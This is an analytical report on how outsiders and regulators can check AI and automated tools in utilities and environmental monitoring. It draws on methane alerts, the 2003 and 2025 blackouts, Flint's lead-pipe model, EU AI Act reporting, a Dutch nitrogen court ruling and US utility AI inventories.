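Responses to alerts are the weaker part of the programme. OGN News reports that the share of alerts that received a response rose from 1 per cent in 2024 to 12 per cent in 2025. WAM's *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) puts the share at 13 per cent in July 2026, after more than 5,000 alerts in 33 countries. By November, the programme had confirmed action on 46 large sources in 13 countries, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). Dividing the 46 sources by the 5,000 alerts would not give a success rate, because one source can set off many alerts.

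A response also does not mean that the problem has been fixed. New Energy World explains that the recipient has to investigate the cause and report what happened, including whether anyone took action. It adds that a low response rate can reflect technical difficulties rather than indifference.

The UN wants countries to respond to 80 per cent of methane alerts by 2030, and Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026) says ten countries had reached that rate by June. If 13 per cent of 5,000 alerts received a response, there were about 650 responses. Even if all of them came from those ten countries, a response rate of at least 80 per cent means the ten received at most about 810 alerts. Assuming the figures cover the same period, more than four-fifths of the alerts therefore went to countries below the target. The number of countries that meet it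 could keep rising while most large leaks still go unanswered.

An operator's failure to reply is a problem for verification as well as for the climate. The programme's analysts don't learn what caused the plume or whether the programme named the right facility, so they lack confirmed data they could have used to improve the model.

### Whether monitoring mainly catches small offenders

The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research and advocacy organisation, warns in a report that AI monitoring can expose small-scale fishers, artisanal miners and local communities to enforcement while financiers and criminal networks go undetected. This is plausible because satellites can detect a boat but not the person who profits from its fishing. However, the report draws on a workshop with 26 participants, further consultations and published literature, and did not measure who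 gets caught through these systems.

Neither the methane programme nor the Wisconsin research fits the first half of the warning. The programme's satellites detect very large leaks, many of them at oil and gas facilities, whose operators are not small offenders. In Wisconsin, the researchers searched around large farms, and the law exempted the manure they found from small ones.

Brazil is closer to the pattern, but the evidence is incomplete. The average embargo covers 15 hectares, but Ibama's figures don't show how big the affected properties are, and a clearing of that size may belong to a very large ranch. Researchers could combine the public embargo map with the land register to compare small and large properties. They would also need to know how much illegal clearing each group does, because more embargoes on small farms would not be unfair if small farms did more of the clearing.

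The second half of the warning, that networks escape, is better supported. Ibama says it places the embargo on the land partly because offenders are often hard to identify and sometimes organised. Blocking sales and credit affects more than the person who cut down the trees, but someone who paid for the clearing and registered the land in another name could remain unknown. The wildlife-monitoring system wpsWatch has a similar limit. It processes about 40,000 camera images a day and has contributed to several arrests, but a camera in a nature reserve doesn't show who buys from the poachers it photographs.

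The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime also describes Ouro Alvo, a Brazilian police programme better suited to finding networks. The police compare the chemical make-up of seized gold with samples from known mining areas, and use AI to help check trade records for inconsistencies. This can show that gold did not come from the mine named in its papers, which more satellite images or a better model for analysing them would not show.

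### Making polluters and governments easier to check

Monitoring can also benefit the public, because without it outsiders often have to rely on what polluters report. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Remote Sensing-Based Monitoring Networks* notes that official methane estimates rely on companies' self-reported calculations. One study it cites found that emissions from American oil and gas fields were roughly three times the government's figure, and another, based on aircraft measurements, found more than four times the official estimate. Independent measurements like these can be useful even if some detections are wrong, as long as the errors aren't mostly in the same direction.

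AI monitoring also makes governments easier to check. The methane programme tracks how often each country responds to its alerts, so citizens can ask why their own government does not respond. In Wisconsin, the alerts exposed a gap in the law by showing how much winter spreading it allows. The advocacy group valued the tool more than the department did, because evidence of legal but harmful spreading could support the group's case for stricter rules.

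Outsiders can repeat only as much of the analysis as the agency's published data allow. The Wisconsin researchers published enough data for outsiders to recalculate precision. To look for missed breaches, outsiders would also need images of places where the model found nothing, and those came from a commercial subscription. An agency could buy a licence that allowed it to publish a random sample of these images. In the example with 100,000 sites, volunteers who checked 5,000 unflagged images would expect to find about five breaches, if all the breaches were visible from above. Five is too few for a precise estimate, but they would give the agency real examples of what its model misses.

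## What incident investigations show

After a large failure, investigators can often get records that utilities rarely publish, such as recordings of control-room phone calls and second-by-second measurements. Official inquiries into the North American blackout of August 2003 and the Iberian blackout of April 2025 relied on such records. Ordinary automation played a part in both blackouts, but neither inquiry lists AI among the causes. A third case, in Flint, Michigan, did involve machine learning. The city used a model to find lead water pipes, dropped it, and then had to bring it back. The evidence on Flint comes mainly from the model's makers and from journalists.

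### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

The 2003 blackout hit an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company whose control room lost its alarms without anyone there noticing. The alarm software stalled while processing an alarm, and the company had not set up an alert for that kind of failure. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct measurements, but operators rely on alarms because nobody can watch so many values at once.

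| Time | Event | Response in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Nobody seems to notice |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm appears |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, phones about the line | Staff find no sign of the event and drop the matter |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled program moves to the backup | Only the IT staff get an automatic page |
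| 14:54 | The backup server fails too | The IT staff start repairs without telling the operators |
| 15:05 | A second line touches a tree and shuts down | Nobody notices |
| 15:08 | The IT staff restart the main server and think it works | The alarms stay frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP phones again, with confirmation from the site | An operator replies that there have been no alarms, so there is no problem |
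| 15:32 | A third line touches a tree and shuts down | Nobody notices |
| 15:41 | The line AEP phoned about shuts down for good | No alarm appears |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that nothing is updating | This is the first clear evidence that anyone in the room has understood |
| 16:05 | Another major line shuts down, and the failure starts to spread beyond Ohio | It is too late to contain it |

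FirstEnergy's operators had worked without alarms for 88 minutes before one of them reported the problem. They had more information than the operator in the night-shift example, whose display repeated a single stuck sensor. The regional grid coordinator, a nuclear plant, FirstEnergy's own field staff and AEP all phoned with correct information. But the operators doubted the callers because the alarm system was silent, when they could have used the calls to work out that it had failed. AEP's staff also began to doubt themselves, and a minute after the second call they dismissed their own correct record of the fault as a fluke.

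The equipment showed some signs of trouble. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds. The pens on the paper charts drew flat lines because they repeated the last valid reading, and a flat line is easy to mistake for steady conditions. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed the charts.

FirstEnergy's operators also had time to act. According to the Task Force's modelling, cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the shutdown at 16:05. They therefore had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but they lacked the knowledge to use it.

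NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. The record supports this. The alarm software had failed before, and FirstEnergy had already decided to replace the whole control system. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow into its lines, causing three to shut down while carrying less than their emergency limits. The regional coordinator should have been a second check, but its analysis software was not working properly, and it discovered the 15:05 failure only that evening.

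The alarm software contained no learned model, but silence from an AI warning tool could mislead operators in the same way. A regular test signal would have exposed the stall in Ohio within minutes. Such a signal would help less with a learned model, because it can show that the program is running but not that the model still detects a developing fault.

### Spain and Portugal in 84 seconds

The Iberian blackout developed much faster. The main account comes from an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. Two experts from unaffected grid companies led the panel, whose 49 members came from grid companies, regional coordination centres and regulators.

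The blackout was a failure of voltage control. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, power began to oscillate across the grid, and Spanish and French operators calmed it by switching in lines and reducing exports. This worked, but it also raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes what followed, starting at 12:32:00:

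| Seconds after 12:32:00 | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 76 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 77–78 | A further 928 MW disconnects in several regions |
| 79 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 81 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
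| 84 | The last link to France disconnects |

Every power station that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power. This pushed the voltage higher, so that more stations disconnected to protect themselves.

Operators had shunt reactors that could have helped. These large coils absorb reactive power, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) estimates that about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the others minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip. In Spain, people had to decide on each reconnection and switch it manually. An operator who reacted as soon as the voltage began to rise would have had 57 seconds before the first large loss, and then 22 seconds before the grids fell out of step. The real-time procedure that Koster and colleagues propose for TenneT allows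 up to five minutes for the calculation alone.

Under Europe's official incident scale, the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal ranks at the most severe level, but the high voltage in Spain that led to it does not count as a violation. According to an extract from the panel's report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage there was more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for 16 seconds, while the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. If a warning model were trained only on officially recorded voltage violations, its training data would not have included the rise in Spain.

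Automatic systems did not save the grid either. Emergency schemes cut off customers as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, rather than a rapid rise in voltage. Protection devices at some power stations had more sensitive settings than the rules allowed and disconnected the stations too early. Some of the automation therefore made matters worse, and the reactors lacked automatic control when it was needed. The panel recommends adding it, in line with Bainbridge's view that failures lasting seconds need an automatic response.

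People could have made a difference earlier in the day. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, assessed the grid's security and concluded that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. Red Eléctrica (2025) says its daily calculations always assumed that power stations would meet their obligations. Several large stations often supplied less voltage control than required, and pv magazine reports that the operators could not see this shortfall in real time.

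The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the collapse. Effective oversight would therefore have meant questioning the assumed reserve that morning, using data on what each power station actually supplied. Even if an AI adviser had recommended the right switching action at 12:32:10, someone would still have had to carry it out in time.

### Flint drops its model

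Flint had to replace lead pipes after corrosive river water released lead into its drinking water, but the city did not know which homes had them. Its old hand-drawn records were wrong almost half the time.

*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that uses property records, water tests and unreliable old maps to predict where lead pipes are. The model selects the homes where an inspection would reduce uncertainty most, learns from the results, and then estimates the probability of lead for the remaining homes. The researchers tested it on neighbourhoods it had not trained on, because nearby houses tend to have similar pipes and testing on homes close to the training homes would have been too easy.

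Flint used the model in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 it hired the engineering firm AECOM, which used its own method to choose sites. The yearly counts below come from MLive's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say* and include galvanised pipes, which the city also replaced.

| Period | Who or what guided the choice | Excavations | Hazardous pipes found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
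| 2017 | The model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
| 2018 | AECOM | 10,531 | About 1,567 | 15% |
| 2019 | The model again | Not given | Not given | Close to the level before 2018 |

Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (2019) that the early share was about 80 to 82 per cent. The 2019 result comes from Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, who also calculate what the difference cost. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for digging without finding one to replace. If r is the share of excavations that succeed, then

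cost per replaced pipe = $5,000 + $3,000 × (1/r − 1)

This comes to about $6,300 at 70 per cent and $22,000 at 15 per cent. In 2018 the city spent about $27 million digging up nearly 9,000 pipes that did not need replacing.

Webb and colleagues show that plenty of lead was left to find in 2018, which counts against the explanation that the year's figure was low because the model had already led workers to most of it. AECOM dug 1,565 times in its five busiest voting precincts, where the model gave probabilities between 5 and 35 per cent. It dug only 74 times in the five precincts with the highest probabilities, 84 to 93 per cent, and nearly all of those excavations found hazardous pipes. The recovery in 2019 also counts against this explanation. The model's ranking of neighbourhoods was more reliable than its exact percentages. In AECOM's five busiest precincts, it would have predicted about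 300 hazardous pipes, but workers found about 130.

Accounts differ on why the city dropped the model. Bridge Michigan's *How U-M data nerds helped Flint find homes dangerous lead pipes* calls the reasons unknown and says the researchers offered AECOM their data. According to WIRED, the project's manager told the city council that his team had been offered only a "heat map" of likely locations. Webb and colleagues, however, say AECOM had the precinct figures.

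Residents also had reasons to distrust the model. WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning* reports complaints from people who saw workers replace their neighbours' pipes and leave theirs in the ground. The success rate also counts an excavation that finds copper as a failure, even though a worried family learns from it that their pipe is safe.

Even so, setting the model aside made the programme much worse at its main task of removing hazardous pipes quickly with limited money. Human override is therefore not always the cautious choice. However, this case involved one organisation's decision to abandon a model for a year, so it provides little evidence about operators who reject single recommendations during a shift.

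The mistake was also unusually easy to see, because every excavation showed what was actually underground, and a 2017 legal settlement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, made the results public. Another settlement in March 2019 required the city to use the model again, according to BlueConduit, the company behind it.

### Why failed models may not appear in reports

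None of these cases involved the failure of a learned model in a utility. A low number of official reports of such failures would be reassuring only if investigators would have heard about the failures had they happened.

Limited deployment could explain much of the gap for electricity grids, where most of the tools described earlier only advise people or sort paperwork. Good engineering may also explain some of it. Where AI controls equipment, as in Google's cooling plants, separate limits and fallback rules stop many errors from becoming accidents. Errors within those limits waste some electricity but don't lead to an inquiry.

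Other failures may go unrecorded. Investigators usually start from a visible disaster, so they never see bad advice that an operator rejects. If the operator follows the advice, the report may blame the operator. The 2003 inquiry listed "inadequate situational awareness" as a cause, and a future inquiry could easily put a misleading AI display under the same heading. In environmental monitoring, a model that misses an illegal clearing usually produces no incident at all. Recorded AI failures are probably scarce mainly because of limited deployment in grids and missing reports in environmental monitoring, but nobody can confirm this without better records.

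Case reports cannot show how often AI fails, however many are collected. FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarm software had also failed before August 2003, but those earlier failures caused no well-known blackout. The 2003 case shows that a silent alarm failure can leave a control room unaware for 88 minutes, but not whether this happens after one such failure in two or one in 200.

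Comparisons between utilities have the same problem. Suppose that 20 utilities use AI and 1,000 do not, and that in one year three of those with AI and ten of those without it have a serious control failure. The failure rates are 15 per cent and 1 per cent, but AI looks safer if only the failures are counted. A regulator would need to know how many systems are in use, for how many hours and for what tasks. Flint could calculate a success rate because somebody recorded every excavation, including the ones that found nothing.

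### What the AI Act will require companies to report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights law, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "indirectly" can cover cases where a person followed bad advice from an advisory system.

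The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. A utility that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. Until the provider has informed the authority, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. For a controller that retrains every day, this presumably means stopping the retraining or at least saving the version that was running.

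The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so for infrastructure it will in practice start in December 2027. The exemption for older systems applies too. If other EU law already requires equivalent reporting from a provider, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

The reporting requirement would not have captured any of the three cases. The blackouts did not involve a high-risk AI system, and in Flint the harm came from not using the model. If a learned alarm filter had failed in Ohio, the filter would probably have counted as high-risk under the draft guidelines, because operators relied on it for decisions about critical functions. But it is debatable whether a blackout is "irreversible" when power returns within a day. A provider could more confidently report the blackout on the grounds that it caused deaths or property damage.

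The reporting duty does not cover near misses. If an operator spots a dangerous recommendation and rejects it, no harm follows and nobody has to report it. The authority will hear about cases in which oversight failed but not those in which it worked, and it would need both to judge how well people catch errors. If an outage-warning tool outside the high-risk class misses a blackout, the Act does not require anyone to report that either.

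### Records that separate model errors from operator errors

Investigators can struggle to get evidence even when they have legal powers and no AI is involved. ENTSO-E had considerable difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies. The Spanish government's investigation into whether a cyberattack had caused the blackout involved more than 75 people, 133 gigabytes of records and visits to 14 companies, according to Comité 28A's *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*. Nearly a year after the blackout, the European panel still could not explain why some small wind and solar plants had reduced their output or disconnected. It wants companies to be able to supply standardised data within 24 hours of a major event.

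An investigation of an AI system would need the usual measurements and several further records, all timed by the same clock.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The readings the system received, and independent measurements | Whether its data were correct |
| The exact model version, settings and output | Whether the same version makes the same decision again |
| The screens and alarms in the control room | What the operator could see |
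| Displays opened, overrides and phone calls | What the operator checked and did |
| Commands that reached the equipment, and its response | Whether the plant carried out the decision |

In the night-shift example, suppose the level sensor stuck at 02:50 and the tank ran dry at 03:40. The controller's output log shows only that it left the pumps off, which could result from a model error or a data error. Investigators load the saved version and give it the recorded readings, and it leaves the pumps off again. Then they replace the stuck reading with the true level, calculated from the flow meters. The sensor was at fault if the controller now starts the pumps, and the model was at fault if it still leaves them off.

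The operator's responsibility depends on timing. A refill takes 30 minutes to help, so the operator had to decide by 03:10. If the first unusual flow reading appeared at 03:20, no operator could have saved the tank. If a flow alarm sounded at 02:58 and the operator dismissed it without opening the flow display, operator error is more plausible, though a fair investigator would still ask how many false alarms had sounded that night. If the system had advised the operator to leave the pumps off, both could be at fault, and a report that named only one would be incomplete.

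The Act's logging rules would supply part of this, but they do not explicitly require a record of what the operator looked at. Logs must be kept for at least six months. That may be enough to reconstruct one night if somebody secures them promptly, but it is too short to show whether operators had gradually stopped checking over the previous two years.

A small gap in the records can keep investigators from learning who knew about a failure. An operator's log from FirstEnergy's control room has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but the Task Force could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it later. If the operator wrote it at 14:14, someone knew about the failure almost from the start and apparently told nobody, but if not, the whole room may have been unaware. An automatic time stamp would have shown when the operator made the entry.

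## What court rulings, registers and inventories let outsiders see

People outside a utility or agency can often find out that it uses AI, and sometimes what for, but rarely how often the system is wrong or whether staff catch its errors. In 2017, a Dutch court demanded much more openness than this in a dispute about nitrogen from farms.

### A nitrogen calculation that objectors could not check

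Nitrogen from manure and exhaust fumes settles on heaths and peat bogs, where it harms plants that need poor soil. In 2015 the Dutch government started a programme to reduce this deposition while still allowing farms and other businesses to expand. The programme relied on AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a project will add to protected nature areas.

The Raad van State (Council of State) is the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands. Its judgment *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017) explains how much depended on the AERIUS result. A project that added no more than 0.05 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year, about 0.7 grams, needed no permission. A project that added up to 1 mol generally needed no permit, though some owners had to notify the authorities. Above 1 mol, the owner needed a permit, and a farm that increased deposition could get one only if the authority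 allotted it part of a limited allowance.

The government based the allowance on a forecast of how much its new measures would reduce deposition, and it made half of that reduction available for economic activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it forecast a cut of 10 mol per hectare and let new projects add 5. Deposition would fall by 5 if the forecast was right, but it would rise by 1 if the measures achieved a cut of only 4.

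An environmental group challenged the permits of six farms near the Peel, an area of bogs in the south of the country. AERIUS was hardly a secret. Anyone could use it on a public website, where the government had also published 190 factsheets about it. Even so, the court found important gaps, several of which Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, lists. The published material did not explain:

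- how the government had estimated the share of farms that would close;
- how the forecast allowed for the fact that ammonia levels in the air had not been falling for some time;
- whether it allowed for animals moving to farms near the Peel;
- which calculations supported the 0.05 mol threshold.

An authority could defend a permit with a figure from AERIUS, while objectors could not tell what had gone into that figure. The court compared this to a black box and said it could put the parties in unequal positions. Judges also could not review a permit properly without knowing what it was based on.

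The court ordered the responsible ministers to publish all the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme and AERIUS, in good time, in a suitable form and without waiting for a request. Outsiders had to be able to assess the material, or have an expert assess it, and contest it with reasons. This standard is demanding, since the 190 factsheets had failed to meet it.

Benhadi argues that the court was extending its earlier rulings on noise. In a 2015 case about a ring road in Groningen, the minister had left the coordinates in the noise model out of the published report, partly because there were so many of them. The minister argued that an expert could make an appointment to see them. The court rejected this and said the minister should have attached the data, put them online if they were too bulky, or at least stated in the report where people could inspect them.

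Outsiders cannot always check a result from the input data alone, as another noise case from 2014 showed. Someone had entered a correction that the rules did not allow for peak noise, but the software automatically ignored it. An expert who saw only the inputs would have found the error without knowing that it had no effect on the result. Benhadi concludes that the programming choices matter at least as much as the data.

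RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, found that AERIUS processed emissions and modelled deposition correctly. But it found that the government had given no reasons for some policy decisions to use higher emission figures in AERIUS than elsewhere. Outsiders could therefore have good reason to question the results even if the software was sound.

### Whether a learned model could meet the same duty

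AERIUS is a calculation model, so people wrote its formulas and chose its assumptions. The court framed the duty for that kind of model, so the ruling does not settle what an authority would have to publish about a model that learned from data.

An authority could easily meet some of the duty for a learned model by publishing what the model minimises or predicts, which data it was trained on, which readings it received in a particular case, and its alert threshold. If the authority has saved the version it used, an expert can rerun it and check the output. The Groningen ruling suggests that the size of a training set would be a poor excuse for withholding it.

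Assumptions are harder to dispute when the model is a neural network. An objector to an AERIUS calculation can argue that the government expects too many farms to close and ask what happens with a lower figure. A neural network may contain no such figure, and an objector could not tell from its published weights which assumption to dispute.

Test results could fill much of this gap. Suppose an authority uses a learned model to predict noise at homes beside a planned road. The limit is 55 decibels, and the model predicts 54 for a house next to a viaduct. In a test at 400 homes with measured noise, the model's average error was zero, but its predictions averaged 3 decibels too low at the 40 homes near viaducts and about 0.3 too high at the other 360. The best estimate for this house is therefore 57 decibels, which is over the limit. The resident could make this argument without understanding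 how the model works, but only if the authority published the errors separately for homes near viaducts.

The authority could also let people run the model themselves, as they already can with AERIUS. A public website could allow this for a learned model without revealing its weights. An objector could then move the road ten metres or add a noise barrier in the inputs and see whether the predictions change sensibly.

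De Poorter and Goossens, in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht*, argue that courts have to review algorithmic decisions more thoroughly because the administration has less control over them. In Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government*, Goossens goes further and says the government must be able to explain every black box to the public in an accessible way, and to a judge in legal proceedings. He also suggests a supervisory authority or compulsory impact assessments like Canada's, with stricter requirements where the risk is high.

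It is reasonable to demand an explanation, but an explanation alone may be the wrong test for a learned model, because an authority can produce a readable account that does not match what the model does. Test errors for the relevant kind of place are harder to fake, and they address the resident's actual complaint. A learned model could probably satisfy the purpose of the 2017 ruling if the authority published these errors along with the inputs and the saved version of the model, but a model that retrains every day without saving versions could not.

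For many infrastructure systems, the bigger obstacle is getting to court at all. The farm permits were formal decisions that objectors could appeal. *Netherlands* (2026), a study of Dutch administrative law, notes that interest groups can bring such cases if their statutes and activities serve the interests at stake. But *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* explains that someone who objects to the use of an automated process itself must usually go to the civil courts. Residents on a hillside with weak water pressure have no permit to appeal, because the controller only sends commands to pumps.

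### The right to ask for environmental information

Residents may also be able to get information under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that the EU and most European countries have joined but the United States has not. It gives anyone the right to request environmental information from a public authority without stating a reason. The authority must normally answer within one month.

The legal definition of environmental information covers the state of air, water and land, as well as emissions, noise, and activities and plans that affect them. It also covers economic analyses and assumptions used in environmental decisions. Satellite alerts about methane or cleared forest would clearly count, and the forecasts behind a decision to release sewage probably would too. Some private companies with public duties also have to answer requests for this information. In 2015, a British tribunal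 held that these include England's privatised water companies.

Article 4 of the convention allows an authority to refuse a request for information if disclosure would harm public security, legally protected commercial secrets, intellectual property or personal privacy. However, the authority has to interpret these exceptions narrowly and weigh the public interest in disclosure. If it can separate the confidential part of a document from the rest, it has to release the rest. The public has a stronger right to information about emissions, and a company can't keep emissions that matter for the environment secret merely by calling them commercial information.

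For example, suppose a resident asks a water company about an AI system that predicts sewage overflows. The company would find it hard to withhold the times and volumes of past overflows, because they are emissions data. With the predictions for the same dates, the resident could count how many overflows the system missed. The resident wouldn't need the model's code, which the supplier might have a good claim to keep secret, or the exact location of an unguarded control cabinet, which is a plausible security exception.

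Requests can still take a long time. IenW's *Aanvullend besluit 2024 138 inzake emjv agrarische sector* (2025), a decision by the Dutch infrastructure ministry, concerns a December 2024 request for farm data from environmental reports. The ministry decided part of the request in July 2025 but postponed the rest because some emissions data could also identify individual people, directly or indirectly, and the law on this was unclear. The Council of State ruled on related requests that September. A resident who wants to object to a permit may have only a few weeks, so data that arrive nine months later are of little use.

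The right also covers only information that somebody already holds. If a utility has never tested how many faults its operators notice, it does not have to run the test because someone requests the results. The Dutch ruling is stronger in this respect, because it required the ministers to supply what outsiders needed to contest the decision.

### What registers list and what auditors found missing

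A public register lets people learn about algorithms without already knowing what to ask for. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the earliest city registers of algorithms in 2020. Helsinki's first entries were mainly chatbots and library systems, while Amsterdam's included automated parking control and a system that sorts residents' reports about problems in public space. These systems are used in city services, but they are very different from ones that control pumps or switch power grids.

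Both registers have a field for human oversight. Residents can learn from Amsterdam's parking entry that cars with cameras scan number plates and that, when the system finds no payment, an inspector examines the images before the city issues a fine, for example to see whether the driver was only unloading. The entry would be more informative if the city also reported how many proposed fines the inspectors cancel and how many drivers win an appeal.

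An invented entry for the water utility's pump controller shows how little a register can reveal while remaining perfectly accurate.

| Subject | A vague entry | An entry that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Saves energy | Minimises electricity cost, with a minimum pressure in every district |
| Human oversight | An operator supervises the system and can override it | In 24 simulator tests, operators noticed 15 sensor faults in time |
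| Effects | Service remains reliable | Average pressure in each district, before and after installation |
| Changes | The supplier updates the model regularly | The model retrains daily, and the utility keeps each version for two years |

The vague entry would still have been accurate on the night the tank ran dry. From the fuller entry, the public would have learned that operators miss nine out of 24 sensor faults, and people on the hillside would have had the pressure figures they need.

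A register also has to be complete, which is difficult if agencies decide for themselves what to include. In a 2025 audit, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined the state's AI policy and four of its agencies, including the Department of Transportation. According to GovTech's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, the state had no inventory of the AI it was using. None of the four agencies formally required human oversight or had periodically reviewed its AI for accuracy and bias. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had determined that the policy applied.

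New York City has published more, but its list is also incomplete. In 2023 the comptroller criticised the city's approach after auditing a sample of agencies, including the Department of Buildings. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly followed his recommendations. It still had no complete inventory, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. It relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June, but City Hall had announced little about it beyond six budgeted positions.

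The city replied that its annual report for 2026 listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The increase could reflect better disclosure, more use of AI by agencies, or both, so the number alone does not show how complete the list is.

An auditor can estimate how complete a register is by checking it against another source, such as contracts. Suppose a city's register lists 60 tools. The auditor draws a random sample of software contracts, finds 20 that involve AI, and finds only 12 of those on the register. The register then appears to be about 60 per cent complete, which suggests the city has about 100 tools. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 166. Tools that staff built themselves would not appear in the contracts. This is still far better evidence than asking each agency whether it has reported everything.

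### New York's inventories and Connecticut's petition

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for governing AI. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, the utilities will then report twice a year, and the commission will use the reports to decide whether it needs new rules.

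The New York commission's definition of an AI system includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. This is much broader than the high-risk class in the EU's AI Act. Demand forecasters and outage-warning tools belong in a New York inventory, but the European Commission's draft guidelines leave them out of the high-risk class. The New York definition may be too broad, because conventional forecasting programs also make predictions and two utilities could count the same software differently.

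The utilities' public descriptions of their AI are much less specific. Utility Dive reports that Con Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation near its lines. Neither description shows how accurate the system is or what staff do with its output. Six-monthly reports could at least show whether an advisory system has moved to closed-loop control since the last report.

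If the 60 days run from the date of the order, the first inventories were due on 16 November 2026. WXXI News quotes National Grid as saying it would provide one, but the press does not seem to have reported on the contents of any filing yet. The public may not get to read all of them, because New York law lets companies ask to keep trade secrets and sensitive infrastructure details confidential.

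Connecticut is at an earlier stage. On 13 October 2026, Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman, who represents utility customers, asked the state's utility regulator to open a review. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI* reports that Tong and Coleman want utilities to disclose every AI system, its objectives and its level of human oversight. The review would cover how utilities run grids, power plants and water treatment, how they respond to storms, and their outside suppliers. According to the petition, as reported in WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, there is no publicly available information on how much the state's utilities use AI.

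The two officials also cite poor AI forecasts elsewhere, including California wildfires that they say were ten times larger than a utility's AI had predicted. Their claim is a good reason to request the forecasting records, but it does not show whether the utility's previous method would have done better or whether anyone there questioned the forecast.

Connecticut's petition is more useful than a bare inventory because it includes a question about the level of human oversight. But a utility could truthfully answer that an operator approves every recommendation, without showing whether operators catch faults that the AI misses. The regulator would learn more by asking when the utility last tested its operators on such faults, how many faults the test included, and how many the operators caught in time.

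Even if inventories contain little detail about any one system, a regulator with every company's inventory could also count how many companies use AI. That count would matter if a grid can become less stable as AI tools spread, as in RAND's simulation.

### Why adoption surveys say little about oversight

Surveys show how widely utilities say they use AI or plan to. Power Magazine's *Empowering the Grid* cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives in utilities, oil and gas, and renewable energy. Of these, 96 per cent called AI a strategic focus for their companies, while 42 per cent were still exploring it or in the early stages of adopting it.

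These figures are hard to interpret. The article doesn't identify the sponsor or give the exact questions, and its author works for an engineering services company. The sample mixes utilities with oil and gas companies. An executive whose company uses a customer chatbot could give the same answer as one whose company lets a learned controller run its equipment. At most, the survey shows more interest than use, which fits the small number of documented control-room systems.

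Connecticut's press release adds that 47 per cent of American employees say their organisation has integrated AI tools, and that 72 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025. Neither figure is specific to utilities or measures how well people supervise the systems.

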